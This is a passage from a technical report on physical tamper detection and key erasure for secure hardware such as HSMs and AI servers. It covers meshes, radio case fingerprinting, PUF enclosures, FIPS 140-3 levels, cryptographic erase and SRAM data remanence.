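The monitor must tolerate some drift, because an untouched mesh's reading varies from day to day even after the temperature correction. Suppose this variation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 ohm (an invented figure). The alarm goes off if the reading falls below its reference value by more than the threshold. The table shows how often an untouched device would raise a false alarm, and how likely the monitor would be to miss the 2.5-ohm bypass on the day the intruder makes it.

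| Threshold | False alarm about once every | Chance of missing the bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ohm | 6 days | 7% |
| 2 ohms | 6 weeks | 31% |
| 3 ohms | 2 years | 69% |
| 4 ohms | 86 years | 93% |

None of these settings works well, because moving the threshold reduces false alarms only by missing more bypasses. A false alarm on a sealed device usually erases its keys, so an owner would be unlikely to accept one every six weeks, but the settings that avoid false alarms miss most of the bypasses.

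To reduce both missed bypasses and false alarms, the designer has to make the bypass easier to distinguish from drift. Dividing the mesh into 25 separately measured zones gives each zone a resistance of 40 ohms. The bypass still removes 2.5 ohms, now over 6% of the zone's total, while the drift shrinks to about 0.04 ohms if it is proportional to resistance. A threshold of 1 ohm would then catch practically every such bypass and cause almost no false alarms. This requires more wiring and more elaborate measuring circuits.

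Restricting the conditions in which the device may operate also reduces drift. Immler and colleagues report that IBM specifies its 4765 cryptographic coprocessor, whose mesh has gaps of at most 0.3 mm, only for temperatures between 10 and 35 °C. Heat and vibration are often worse in transport than in use, which makes false alarms more likely, so such devices typically travel by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs.

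An intruder can also avoid the mesh. If the case consists of two halves with a mesh in each, a fine needle may fit through the seam. Wrapping a single foil around the device closes the seam, but the device is still vulnerable at the corners and where the cables enter. If the monitoring circuit has a single point of failure, one well-placed probe can disable it. Radio emissions pass through a mesh without disturbing it, so the device also needs shielding and enough space between its chips and its outer wall.

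### Voltage, clock and temperature

Some physical attacks change a chip's operating conditions. When the supply voltage dips, signals inside the chip take longer to arrive, and the chip may skip an instruction or calculate a wrong result. If it skips a password check, the intruder gets in. A clock pulse that comes too early has a similar effect.

In 2022 Intel announced that its 12th-generation Core processors include a circuit that detects the timing failures an attacker causes by disturbing the voltage and clock pins (TechPowerUp, *Intel Introduces First Protections Against Certain Physical Threats*, 2022). Temperature monitors mainly guard against the cooling used in cold boot attacks.

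None of these monitors detects a wire that only picks up a signal. A good probe draws so little current that it hardly changes the signal, and Drimer and colleagues consider such a probe extremely difficult for a device to detect from the inside. In an earlier experiment, Drimer and Murdoch found that payment terminals kept working with two metres of cable between the card and the slot.

### Measuring a whole case with radio

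Meshes are expensive to make and hard to fit around something as large as a server. Staat and colleagues instead used radio waves inside a server's metal case. One antenna sends a signal at many frequencies, and another receives it after it has bounced off the walls and components. The echoes depend on the position of everything in the case, so the strength of the received signal at each frequency works as a fingerprint of the interior.

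The monitor compares each new measurement with a reference taken when the case was known to be intact. If the signal at one frequency has strength $a$ now and had strength $b$ in the reference, the deviation at that frequency is

$$d = 1 - \frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

The value of $d$ is 0 if the strengths are equal, 0.2 if one is double the other, and close to 1 if they are very different. Without this scaling, the strong frequencies would hide changes in the weak ones. The monitor averages $d$ over all frequencies and raises the alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

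To simulate probing, the team had a robot lower medical needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a 0.1 mm thick needle once it was 16 mm inside. The team then tested it in a running Dell server, which has fans, changing temperatures and many parts that absorb radio waves. For ten days, they switched the server's processors between idle and full load while the robot repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm.

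Some frequencies fluctuated a lot even when nobody touched the server. Before the test, the team took 300 measurements under varying load and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. This step needs no examples of attacks, so a manufacturer could do it without drilling holes in every server. The team then chose a threshold that no measurement of the untouched server exceeded.

With this threshold, a laboratory network analyser detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, depending on the time of the measurement. A pair of commercial radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. There were no false alarms, but only because the team chose the threshold to produce none on the same ten days of data. The result doesn't show how often false alarms would occur in the following year, or after a journey in a hot truck. Staat and colleagues say that a real product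 would have to allow for such conditions, and a higher threshold would miss more needles.

The 117 positions also leave out 53 others that the needle could reach, nearly all in a part of the server that the antennas covered poorly. If the system had missed the needle at all 53, the laboratory instrument's detection rate would fall from about 98% to 68%. More antennas would help. Detection is also weak close to the walls, including the underside of a main board mounted near the bottom of the case. The team didn't try a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which would disturb the radio waves less.

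The original design assumed that an intruder couldn't predict how tampering would change the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) points out that a determined intruder could copy or simulate the machine, then transmit a signal that masks the change. A hostile owner with an identical server could well attempt this. The paper's remedy is a panel inside the case with 64 small reflectors, each of which can invert the waves it reflects. The monitor sets the reflectors in a secret pattern and keeps a reference measurement for each pattern, so the intruder doesn't know which signal to imitate.

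They also measured how much the method depends on a wide range of frequencies, which can conflict with radio regulations. In a desktop computer with 250 test holes, a system using 7 GHz of bandwidth detected every insertion of a 0.3 mm needle. With only 20 MHz, it missed 77% of insertions. Changing the reflectors' pattern reduced misses at one frequency to between 36% and 70%, and the team reports further gains from choosing patterns deliberately. Here too, the threshold was the largest deviation they had seen in the untouched computer.

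### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann make a cheap, coarse mesh hard to attack by spinning it. In their inertial hardware security module (HSM), the mesh turns around a stationary computer at about 1,000 revolutions per minute. An intruder who wants to solder a bypass has to stop the mesh or move their tools along with it.

An accelerometer on the mesh measures the rotation. At a distance $r$ from the axis and an angular speed $\omega$, the centrifugal acceleration is

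$$a = \omega^2 r.$$

At 1,000 revolutions per minute and 10 cm from the axis, the acceleration is about 110 times the Earth's gravity. Halving the speed cuts the acceleration to a quarter, a change even a cheap sensor can detect. A speed sensor on the motor would be less secure, because somebody could cut the mesh loose from the shaft and leave the motor running.

People can tolerate about 20 g for a few seconds, so nobody can move with the mesh while soldering it. A robot could, but to stay over the same 5 mm patch for ten seconds, it would have to match the mesh's speed to within 50 parts per million. It would then have to open a hole in the moving mesh large enough for a stationary probe to reach the computer inside.

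The prototype had room for one or two Raspberry Pi computers, each about the size of a bank card. Its mesh was made of ordinary circuit boards and turned by a small drone motor. A lamp shining on solar cells powered the sensor. The prototype vibrated, but once clamped to a workbench it ran at over 1,000 revolutions per minute, and its power and data links kept working. Götte and Scheuermann raised the speed in steps and compared the accelerometer's readings with the formula's predictions. After calibration, the error was below 0.5% above 300 revolutions per minute, but reached 8% at 95 revolutions per minute.

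This test covered the speed sensor, and nobody tried to break into the device. Götte and Scheuermann didn't measure false alarms either. They argue that these should be rare, because the strong 2011 earthquake in Japan produced only about 0.3 g and a car crash at 30 km/h about 10 g, far below the mesh's normal 110 g. Their argument is convincing if the alarm waits for a large slowdown. If it went off at a deviation of 0.5%, the limit of the sensor's accuracy, half a g would be enough to trigger it, and a technician bumping into the device might cause that. The spinning mesh needs a threshold too, though it can be set within a much wider range.

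The known weak spot is the shaft, because the mesh moves slowly near its axis and has a hole where the shaft passes through. The prototype leaves this hole unprotected, though the paper suggests covering it with a second moving mesh. Unlike an ordinary mesh, the moving mesh can have gaps that let cooling air through, because it only has to sweep past each point once per turn.

### The IBM 4758

In the late 1990s, IBM combined most of the established methods in one product, the IBM 4758. It was a plug-in card containing a complete small computer, meant to run programs safely even if an adversary had direct physical access to it (Smith and Weingart, *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor*, 1999). The card had a 486-class processor, 4 MB of working memory, dedicated encryption chips and a random number generator that drew on electronic noise (Weingart, *4758 PCI Cryptographic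 Adapter/Secure Processor*, 1999).

The main barrier was a new flexible mesh, which IBM developed because older designs were inadequate or impossible to manufacture. According to Drimer and colleagues, it had several dense layers of non-metallic tracks set in a hard filling. The filling looked like the tracks and reacted similarly to chemicals, so an intruder who dissolved or scraped away one would probably destroy the other. An outer metal shell protected the mesh from accidental damage and reduced radio leakage. The card monitored the mesh for cuts, short circuits and changes in conductivity, and had temperature and radiation sensors to protect its memory. Its cables left along a winding path between layers of foil, so there was no straight channel for a probe.

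The IBM 4758's tamper response stayed active from the factory until the end of the card's life. *Building the IBM 4758 secure coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 2001) describes how each layer of software checked the next before running it at start-up. The mesh and the software checks are both necessary, because a malicious program could request the keys without disturbing the mesh, and an intruder with a probe could rewrite the memory to defeat the checks.

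The card received the first certificate issued at the highest level of the US government's standard, then called FIPS 140-1. Staat and colleagues, writing in 2021, knew of no publicly reported real-world attack that had defeated a modern HSM's physical protection. This gives limited support to RAND's low estimate of a criminal group's chances against purpose-built hardware, because manufacturers keep their designs secret and few attackers would publish a success. Researchers have stolen all of an HSM's secrets through flaws in its software, without opening it.

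### Certified terminals and a paperclip

The two payment terminal models that Drimer and colleagues studied had passed official evaluations too. Visa's rules offered several ways to qualify, such as showing that defeating the tamper detection would cost over $25,000 per terminal, or that planting a device to steal PINs would take more than ten hours. Drimer and colleagues bought two of each model online for less than $20 apiece and found that neither model qualified in any of these ways.

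The team could read card details and PINs from both terminals without defeating the sensors. Both terminals protected their stored cryptographic keys fairly well, with a filled and mesh-wrapped processor in the Ingenico. But when a customer inserted a card, its details and the PIN travelled as plaintext on a data line that ran outside the best-protected area. The Ingenico had a compartment at the back for optional expansion cards, with holes in the circuit board behind it. A bent paperclip pushed through one of these holes touched the data line and left no visible mark. On the Dione, the team drilled a 0.8 mm hole in the back and inserted a 4 cm needle. Either attack took minutes with some practice and captured enough information to make a working magnetic-strip copy of the card. The team repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC and recorded a journalist's card details and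 PIN without setting off the alarm.

Most of the individual protections worked as intended, but the product designs let secrets travel outside the security boundary, and the evaluators still approved them. An AI server could have the same flaw if a well-sealed accelerator sent plaintext over an unsealed link.

The terminals' designers and buyers also had little reason to fix the problem. Shops chose terminals from a list approved by the banks, but cardholders lost the money, and British banks often accused them of carelessness. Drimer and colleagues found that the terminals guarded the secrets of banks and merchants better than those of customers. A certificate is therefore most reliable for the people the evaluation was designed to protect. For an outside party that wants to trust an AI company's records, it would matter who wrote the test and whom they expected to cheat.

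### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3 is the current US standard for cryptographic modules, which include HSMs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2019 and took most of the requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) lists physical security as one of 11 areas. The table follows the summary of the standard's physical security levels in AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), a guide for makers of devices that contain AMD chips.

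| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, and an opaque cover that hides the interior |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, numbered seals, detection at removable covers and doors with immediate erasure of unprotected keys, and resistance to probing through openings; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, or tests under those conditions |
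| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure; active protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults |

The difference between Levels 3 and 4 matters most when an attacker drills through the case. Level 3 requires sensors only where the case is meant to open. Amazon's HSM, which has a lid switch, held a Level 3 physical rating under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. Level 4 requires detection wherever somebody might try to get in, which in practice usually means a mesh around the whole device.

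Protection can vary widely within the same certification level. Immler and colleagues compared two modules certified at FIPS 140-2 Level 4, IBM's 4765 and one from HP's Atalla line. IBM's mesh had gaps of no more than 0.3 mm and a layout that varied between devices. HP's mesh was a single loop with tracks and gaps 1 mm wide, so by the rule of three track widths, a drill of almost 3 mm might get through without cutting a track. The HP module also had a Level 3 certificate, and the only apparent difference at Level 4 was that extreme temperatures triggered erasure.

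A certificate covers one version of a device, and only the parts inside its declared boundary. IBM sold a variant of the 4758, the Model 13, with the same basic hardware but weaker tamper detection and a Level 3 certificate instead of Level 4 (IBM, 2000). A buyer who checked only the product's name could get the wrong one. A certified chip also doesn't make the machine around it secure. AMD offers a circuit that monitors for tampering and erases keys, but says that the device's manufacturer must integrate it and supply the coatings and enclosure. Certificates also go out of date. Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?* notes that FIPS 140-2 validations moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026.

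The standard was not meant to certify protection against a foreign state's best laboratory. The NIST division responsible for it writes guidelines for the cost-effective protection of federal information "other than national security-related information", according to NIST's *Special Publication 800-140*. The levels specify features that a device must have, but not the attacker's budget that it must withstand. Visa's rules did include a budget, of $25,000, but RAND assumes $1 million for a crime syndicate and $1 billion for a top-priority state operation. A Level 4 certificate is therefore good evidence that a device will detect an ordinary drill, but much weaker evidence that it will detect a state's best attempt to open it.

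## How does detection continue after the power is cut?

A tamper monitor that runs only on mains power stops when someone unplugs the server. An intruder could then open the server, fit an interposer, close the lid and restore the power, and the lid switch would show a closed case again. Light sensors, radio antennas and the spinning mesh have the same weakness because they also need electricity.

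Designers have three ways to detect tampering that happens while the power is off. A battery can power the sensors for years, and a capacitor can power them for hours or days. The third option is to build the enclosure as a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a key from manufacturing variations. Physical damage to the enclosure changes the key. A PUF needs no power while the machine is off, because the damage will still be there at the next start-up.

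### The circuits that stay on

A battery-backed device has an always-on power domain, a small group of circuits with its own supply. It contains the sensors, the supervisory circuit that reads them, and a little volatile memory for the keys. These circuits run on mains power when it is available and switch to the battery when it fails, while everything else in the machine loses power.

The arrangement is secure because the monitor and the memory holding the keys share one power supply. An intruder who removes the battery to stop the monitor also cuts power to the memory, and the keys disappear. If the keys were in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, the intruder could disable the monitor and then read them with no time limit. Immler and colleagues rule out ordinary non-volatile storage for this reason. To prevent a cold boot attack, which reads memory before its contents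 fade, a careful design also treats a missing battery as an alarm and overwrites the keys using energy from a small capacitor.

This protects only secrets in volatile memory. A key burned into fuses, like the identity key in NVIDIA's GPUs, stays on the chip whether or not a battery is connected.

The battery can sit outside the sealed case, where a technician can reach it, because removing it erases the keys. HP's Atalla module draws on two batteries on its carrier board and eight more on an expansion card. The technician has to replace a battery while the mains or another battery is supplying power. Otherwise the device erases its keys, because its circuits can't distinguish a mistaken replacement from an attack.

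Storage drains the battery faster than normal use because the battery has to power the monitor all day, while in a running server it supplies almost no power. The manufacturer can't save energy by waiting until delivery to arm the monitor, since an intruder could open the device on the way. Once the battery is empty, the keys are gone and nobody can be sure that the hardware is intact. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, also object that a battery adds weight and makes the system less robust. The weight hardly matters in an AI server, but the storage limit would matter to a company that keeps spare machines for years.

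### How long does the reserve last?

The energy in a capacitor depends on the square of its voltage. If a capacitor of capacitance $C$ starts at voltage $V_1$ and the monitor stops working below $V_2$, the usable energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}C\,(V_1^2 - V_2^2).$$

A capacitor of 1 farad, which is large for electronics, gives 8 joules as it falls from 5 V to 3 V. A monitor that draws 50 microwatts could run on this for 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. A 3 V lithium cell with a capacity of 1 ampere-hour, about the size of a thick coin, holds

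$$3 \times 1 \times 3{,}600 = 10{,}800 \text{ joules},$$

which would run the same monitor for nearly 7 years.

Both figures are too high, because capacitors leak and batteries slowly discharge by themselves. Suppose the capacitor leaks 10 microamperes and the cell loses 1% of its capacity per year (assumed values, but plausible at room temperature). At an average of 4 V, the leak wastes 40 microwatts, almost as much as the monitor uses, and the running time falls from 44 hours to about 25. The cell loses 10 milliampere-hours a year to self-discharge while the monitor uses 146, so the cell's life falls only from 6.8 years to 6.4. Heat speeds up both losses. If the cell lost 5% a year, it would last about 5 years.

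A capacitor is better suited to a single last action, such as erasing the keys. If erasing them takes 1 watt for 10 milliseconds, it needs 0.01 joules, which a 1.25-millifarad capacitor can supply over the same voltage range. The capacitor also recharges whenever mains power returns, so nobody has to replace it every few years.

The size of the power reserve mainly determines how long an honest owner can leave the machine unplugged without losing its keys. A day may be enough for a server that can fetch a new key over the network, but a device that holds the only copy of a key needs years. A bigger reserve doesn't necessarily make the device more secure. A hostile owner can wait 25 hours or 7 years for the reserve to run out, but he gains nothing if the keys are erased when it does.

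### When the reserve runs low

A monitor should act before its battery runs out. With the 1 Ah cell above, a warning at 10% of capacity would leave about eight months to replace it. Many lithium cells hold a nearly constant voltage until shortly before they are empty, so it helps to estimate the remaining charge from the time spent on battery power as well as from voltage. The designer also has to decide what the device does if nobody responds to the warning.

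| Policy | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Erase | The device destroys its keys while it still has the energy | A forgotten battery puts the machine out of service |
| Seal until inspected | The device refuses to work until an authorised person has examined and cleared it | Any secret left inside is unguarded once the reserve is empty |
| Record the gap | The device notes that monitoring stopped, and continues when power returns | Anyone can open it unobserved at the cost of one log entry |

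Erasing is the best choice for the key to the weights, because the owner can issue a new one. If the machine also needs a new identity, a technician may have to visit it.

Some HSMs already use sealing in response to tampering. Thales' *Tamper Protection* explains that the company's Luna modules lock after a tamper event until the appropriate authority clears the event or someone resets the module. If a low battery triggered the same lock, it would keep people from trusting a machine that someone might have altered. It wouldn't stop an intruder from reading a key left in non-volatile memory. Its protection also depends on the inspection, since an inspector who checks the seals may miss an interposer that a supplier or a patient owner hid under a memory module.

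Recording the gap does not keep data secret, but it suits audit logs, which have to survive an alarm. A reader of the log can then decide how far to trust the entries after the gap. The device needs enough energy to write its last entry and an outside source of time when it restarts, because its own clock stops when the battery fails.

An AI server could use all of these policies at once. It could erase the key to the weights, mark the gap in its log, and receive a new key only after an inspection.

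### A better measurement than a battery can afford

Batteries also limit how well a device can examine its enclosure. Obermaier and Immler argue that a battery-backed monitor has to use so little power that it can't measure sensitively. The circuit that Immler and colleagues later built for their own enclosure draws 0.6 watts, 12,000 times as much as the 50-microwatt monitor, and would use up the energy of the 1 Ah cell in 5 hours. One quick measurement of the whole enclosure takes about 38 milliseconds. Taking one a minute and switching off in between would make that energy last almost 11 months, but an intruder would have nearly a minute between measurements.

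A circuit inside a PUF enclosure measures the enclosure only while the machine has mains power. The enclosure stores no key while the machine is off, so there is none to guard or erase. At start-up, the circuit measures the enclosure and derives the key again. If someone has drilled through the enclosure in the meantime, the measurements give a different key, which won't decrypt the data.

In 2018 the group presented B-TREPID, an envelope that wraps around a circuit board, with two layers of electrodes between two layers of shielding. It required a customised manufacturing process, but ordinary makers of flexible circuit boards can produce its 2019 successor, a pair of covers that sit above and below the board. The team built 115 of the top covers, each 140 by 140 mm, and aimed for protection comparable to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2.

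### What the circuit measures

Each cover has 16 transmitting electrodes on one layer and 16 receiving electrodes on another. Wherever a transmitting electrode crosses a receiving one, they form a small capacitor. Each pair crosses about 1,800 times, giving a total capacitance of about 50 picofarads per pair. Etching leaves every track slightly different in width and roughness, so no two covers are exactly alike. The capacitance typically varies by around 30 femtofarads, less than a thousandth of the total.

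To isolate this variation, the circuit compares neighbouring electrodes. It sends a sine wave into one transmitting electrode and the inverted wave into the next, then measures the current at a receiving electrode. If the two capacitances are $C$ and $C + \Delta C$, the current is

$$I = j\omega V C - j\omega V (C + \Delta C) = -j\omega V\,\Delta C,$$

where $V$ is the amplitude of the wave, $\omega$ its angular frequency, and $j$ the imaginary unit, which marks a shift in phase. The large common part $C$ cancels out, and only the difference remains. The 16 transmitting electrodes form 8 pairs, so with 16 receiving electrodes the cover yields 128 such differences.

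A cover that measures capacitance is also harder to bypass than one that measures resistance. While the machine is off, an intruder could measure a track's resistance and replace the track with a matching resistor. Matching a few femtofarads is much harder, and nearby objects also affect the reading. Even a fine probe adds more than 20 femtofarads, nearly as much as the variation the intruder is trying to measure.

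### From noisy readings to an exact key

A cryptographic key must be identical to the last bit every time, but the readings vary slightly between measurements. The device deals with this in several steps, starting with enrolment, which happens once in the factory.

At enrolment, the circuit sorts each of the 128 readings into one of 40 intervals. Each interval is about 500 points wide, where a point is the smallest step the circuit can register. Suppose one reading is 620. It falls into the interval from 500 to 1,000, whose centre is 750, so the device stores the offset, –130, in ordinary memory. The interval itself is secret, so the device doesn't store it. The stored offsets are called helper data, and an intruder may read them.

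Years later, noise changes the same reading to 480, which falls in the interval below. The device subtracts the stored offset of –130 and gets 610, which is in the right interval. The correction works as long as the reading has moved by less than half an interval, or 250 points. A drill that shifts the reading by 1,000 points still puts it in the wrong interval.

Averaging ten measurements reduces the noise to less than a third and takes about 0.4 seconds for the whole cover. Immler and colleagues chose the intervals so that, at room temperature, each reading falls in the wrong interval at most 0.1% of the time. With 128 readings, at least one could still be wrong in about 12% of start-ups, which would make the machine unusable.

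The device therefore also needs an error-correcting code. At enrolment it stores redundant information about the intervals, called helper data, which it uses at start-up to correct a small number of errors. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) gives a target failure rate below one in a million, or even one in a billion. The device then condenses the corrected intervals into a shorter key, so that someone who knows a few of the intervals still can't predict the key. It uses the key to decrypt and authenticate its firmware and other secrets. Between start-ups, only the encrypted secrets and the helper data remain.

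### Drilling into the cover

Immler and colleagues drilled into several covers and counted how many of the 128 readings moved too far to give the right interval. An intruder who obtained the remaining readings would have to guess the missing ones. Because some intervals are more common than others, the team counts each reading as only 3.46 bits of uncertainty.

| Attack | Readings destroyed | Uncertainty left for the intruder |
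|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | At least 23 expected; 47 and 127 in two of the tests | At least 80 bits |
| 5 mm hole, four cut electrodes reconnected | 18 | 62 bits |
| 0.3 mm hole, cut electrodes reconnected | 8 | About 28 bits |

The unrepaired holes did so much damage because a cut electrode affects every reading it contributes to. Almost no one could guess 80 bits, but the team concedes that guessing 62 bits is now feasible, and an ordinary computer could try all combinations of 28 bits fairly quickly.

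An intruder would still need the other 120 readings, and the team doubts that anyone could get them through a single 0.3 mm hole. The 5 mm attack was also made easier because the researchers had removed the chip's packaging, left out the heatsink, and reconnected the inner electrodes before mounting the cover. A separate check of the total capacitances would have revealed even the repaired holes. But this check runs inside the device, so it wouldn't stop an intruder who has copied the raw readings and is guessing the rest on another computer.

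The cover's designers ran these tests themselves, and they had no tool for what they call a "Frankenstein" attack, in which an intruder patches the hole with a piece cut from another cover. A hostile owner with several spare devices would be well placed to try it. Two- and three-dimensional X-ray images of the cover showed its regular mesh but nothing that would help predict the readings.

Error correction can't distinguish a reading shifted by heat from one destroyed by a drill, so a code that tolerates many errors makes the device reliable but also helps an intruder. Immler and colleagues expect a careful intruder to work at the enrolment temperature, so that the code's whole error allowance is available to absorb the damage.

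Maringer and Hiller analyse this as a wiretap channel, a standard information-theory model in which a legitimate receiver gets a better signal than an eavesdropper. Here the intact device is the legitimate receiver and gets a slightly noisy copy of the original readings, while the intruder gets a copy with parts missing. With the right code, the device can recover the key but the intruder learns practically nothing about it. In one practical scenario with 3 bits per reading, they calculate that 128-bit security needs at least 459 readings. They show that 1,400 are enough if the attack destroys 18% or 36% of them, depending on the type of attacker.

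The 2019 cover has only 128 readings but divides each more finely, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, Maringer and Hiller prove that earlier helper-data schemes can't reach the required security without leaking information about the key. The PUF enclosure may well be sound in principle, but a high-security version probably needs more electrodes and a better code. The measuring circuit has already become smaller, and *Capacitive Multi-Channel Security Sensor IC for Tamper-Resistant Enclosures* describes a single chip that reads more than 128 capacitive nodes.

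### Temperature and age

A device without a battery doesn't have to stay within a battery's temperature limits. Immler and colleagues tested three covers with one measuring board between –20 and +60 °C, a much wider range than IBM allows for its 4765. After the circuit subtracted the average drift of each group of readings, a representative group moved by less than 130 points, well within an interval. Typically fewer than three to five readings were erratic, which an error-correcting code can handle.

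The team also artificially aged some covers by repeatedly exposing them to 90 °C at 85% humidity. Most readings returned to within 30 points of their original values. The exceptions were in the bent flaps at the edges, which were not fixed in place with resin as they would be in a finished product. The results are encouraging for the material, but three covers are too few to estimate how often a fleet of thousands would lose its keys. The ageing test also left out the measuring circuit.

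If the readings drift too far over the years, the owner can enrol the device again. FORTRESS, a design by Garb, Obermaier and Ferres for a complete HSM built around a PUF envelope, includes re-enrolment and also covers the device's life cycle and shipment. Somebody has to control re-enrolment, because an intruder who could trigger it after drilling a hole would make the damaged enclosure the new reference, and the device would accept it from then on.

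The choice between a battery and a PUF also affects what the owner learns about an attack. A battery-backed monitor reacts during the attack and can record the time. A PUF enclosure gives no alarm while the machine is off. If it has been damaged, it produces the wrong key at the next start-up, but the owner doesn't know when the damage happened and may not know whether an intruder caused it.

### Once the key is in memory

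After start-up, a PUF enclosure has much the same problem as any other device, because the key and the decrypted secrets are now in volatile memory, where an intruder with a probe can read them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which proposes PUF enclosures for AI chips as a way to avoid batteries, therefore suggests that the device keep actively sensing its enclosure after deriving the key. Deriving the key repeatedly would be too slow. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that it might take seconds, while active sensing can respond in closer to milliseconds.

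Immler and colleagues' device alternates between two kinds of measurement for as long as it runs. A fast test looks for cut or short-circuited electrodes. The slower capacitance measurements feed three further checks:

- Each reading must stay within a fixed distance of its value at start-up, which limits slow changes.
- It must not change too much from one measurement to the next, which catches sudden ones.
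- Each total capacitance must stay close to the average of all of them. In the team's tests, a deviation of more than 15% indicated tampering.

If any check fails, the device erases its secrets. The measuring circuit also continuously sends the main system two signals, one of them a pulse whose frequency changes at random. The main system erases its secrets too when these signals stop, so that an intruder cannot disable the alarm by quickly destroying its line.

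Cutting the power just as an intruder breaks through the cover would stop the measurements and might leave traces of the key in memory for a short time. Immler and colleagues note that the device needs enough energy stored inside it to finish erasing its secrets. Even an enclosure without a battery therefore needs a small capacitor.

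## What does erasing the keys achieve?

When a sealed device detects tampering, it usually erases a 32-byte key to protect a terabyte of weights. Without the key, nobody can decrypt the copy of the weights on disk. But a running machine also holds decrypted weights, and erasing the key does nothing to those. Memory chips can hold their contents for some time after they lose power, so the key may not disappear as fast as the designer expects.

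### A hierarchy of keys

Suppose a server stores two 1 TB models, A and B, on its disk. It encrypts each model with a separate 256-bit model key. It stores the model keys on the disk too, but first encrypts them with another key, the root key. Engineers call this wrapping a key.

| Item | Location | Size | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | Battery-backed memory inside the security boundary | 32 bytes | Plaintext |
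| Two model keys | Disk | Under 100 bytes | Encrypted with the root key |
| Weights of two models | Disk | 2 TB | Encrypted with the model keys |

To load model A, the server unwraps A's model key with the root key, then decrypts the weights with the model key. If a tamper alarm erases the root key, nobody can unwrap the model keys, so erasing 32 bytes is enough to make 2 TB of weights unreadable. Any copy of the disk that a thief took earlier also becomes useless, unless the thief has a model key.

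The hierarchy also lets the owner retire model A and keep model B. The owner creates a new root key, rewraps only B's key with it, and erases the old root key. This is safer than just deleting A's wrapped key from the disk, because flash drives often leave old copies in spare cells, and the old root key could still unwrap them.

### When erasing a key counts as erasing the data

The US government's guidance on this method, known as cryptographic erase, is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025). Its second revision came out in September 2025 and replaced the version of 2014. In the public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) write that cryptographic erase typically takes a fraction of a second, while other methods take longer as disks grow. They also set conditions for relying on it:

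- The disk never held the data unencrypted.
- The owner knows where the key is and can erase that part of the device.
- The owner erases every copy of the key, or the keys that wrap it.

An AI developer could easily break the first condition. If it saved a plaintext snapshot of the weights during training and turned on encryption afterwards, some of the plaintext may still be on the drive.

The condition about copies is harder to meet because the developer normally keeps a copy of the model key in a key service so that other servers can run the model. Erasing one server's root key therefore stops whoever has that server from decrypting the weights, but anyone who controls the key service still can. The draft warns against relying on cryptographic erase when backup copies of the key exist, unless the owner is confident about how and where they are stored. According to NIST, the final version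 clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. For erasing the keys themselves, it refers to ISO/IEC 19790, the standard on which FIPS 140-3 is based.

Nobody can confirm a cryptographic erase by looking at the disk, because the ciphertext remains there unchanged. The owner has to trust that the key is gone, which is a good reason to keep the root key in battery-backed memory instead of flash, where ordinary write commands can't reach every cell that may hold an old copy.

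### What remains in a running machine

If the alarm goes off while model A is answering requests, erasing the root key doesn't interrupt the model, because the server unwrapped A's key at start-up and the accelerators already hold the weights in plaintext.

| What remains | Why erasing the root key doesn't affect it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in HBM | The machine has already decrypted them | Overwriting, or enough time without power |
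| Weights and model keys in main memory | The host has already decrypted them | The same, or erasing the memory encryption key if they are in a TEE |
| Session keys for the links | The host and accelerators agreed on them separately | Erasing them at both ends |
| Copies of the model keys elsewhere | They are in a key service, a backup or another server | Erasing each copy |
| Identity keys in fuses | They are a permanent part of the chip | Destroying the chip |

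A session key matters if someone has recorded the traffic between the host and an accelerator. The recording contains the encrypted weights, and anyone who recovers the key can decrypt them.

An identity key doesn't decrypt any weights, but a thief who extracts it can forge attestations. The owner can't erase the key remotely, so the only remedy is to have the key's certificate revoked once the owner knows that the chip has been stolen.

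A good tamper response therefore has to erase the root key, stop the work in progress, and clear the memory that work was using, which is a much larger job than erasing the key alone.

### Overwriting a key or cutting its power

A circuit can erase a key by overwriting it. At 4 bytes per clock cycle and 100 MHz, overwriting a 32-byte key takes 80 nanoseconds. Overwriting needs power and a working circuit, so an intruder who disables either one can prevent it. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) showed on programmable chips that an attacker can halt the tamper response before it erases anything, while the memory keeps its data. They also note that the overwriting itself can leak information.

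The alternative is to cut the power to the memory. This needs only a switch and works even if the rest of the circuit has failed, but the data takes time to fade. Static memory (SRAM), the usual type for such keys, stores each bit in a loop of transistors, and some charge stays in the circuit after the power is cut. Connecting the supply pin to ground drains that charge faster than leaving the pin disconnected.

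Skorobogatov (2002), in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, measured the difference on eight commercial SRAM chips made between 1987 and 2000. He filled each chip with ones or zeros, removed the power, waited, restored the power and counted the bits that had kept their values. The table gives the results for four of the chips at room temperature.

| Chip | Standby current | Retention, supply pin grounded | Retention, supply pin disconnected |
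|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba TC5564 | 1 nA | 3.5 s | 13.1 s |
| Samsung K6T0808 | 9 nA | 1.4 s | 4.6 s |
| Hyundai HY6264 | 357 nA | 34 ms | 67 ms |
| NEC D4364C | 1,697 nA | 12 ms | 37 ms |

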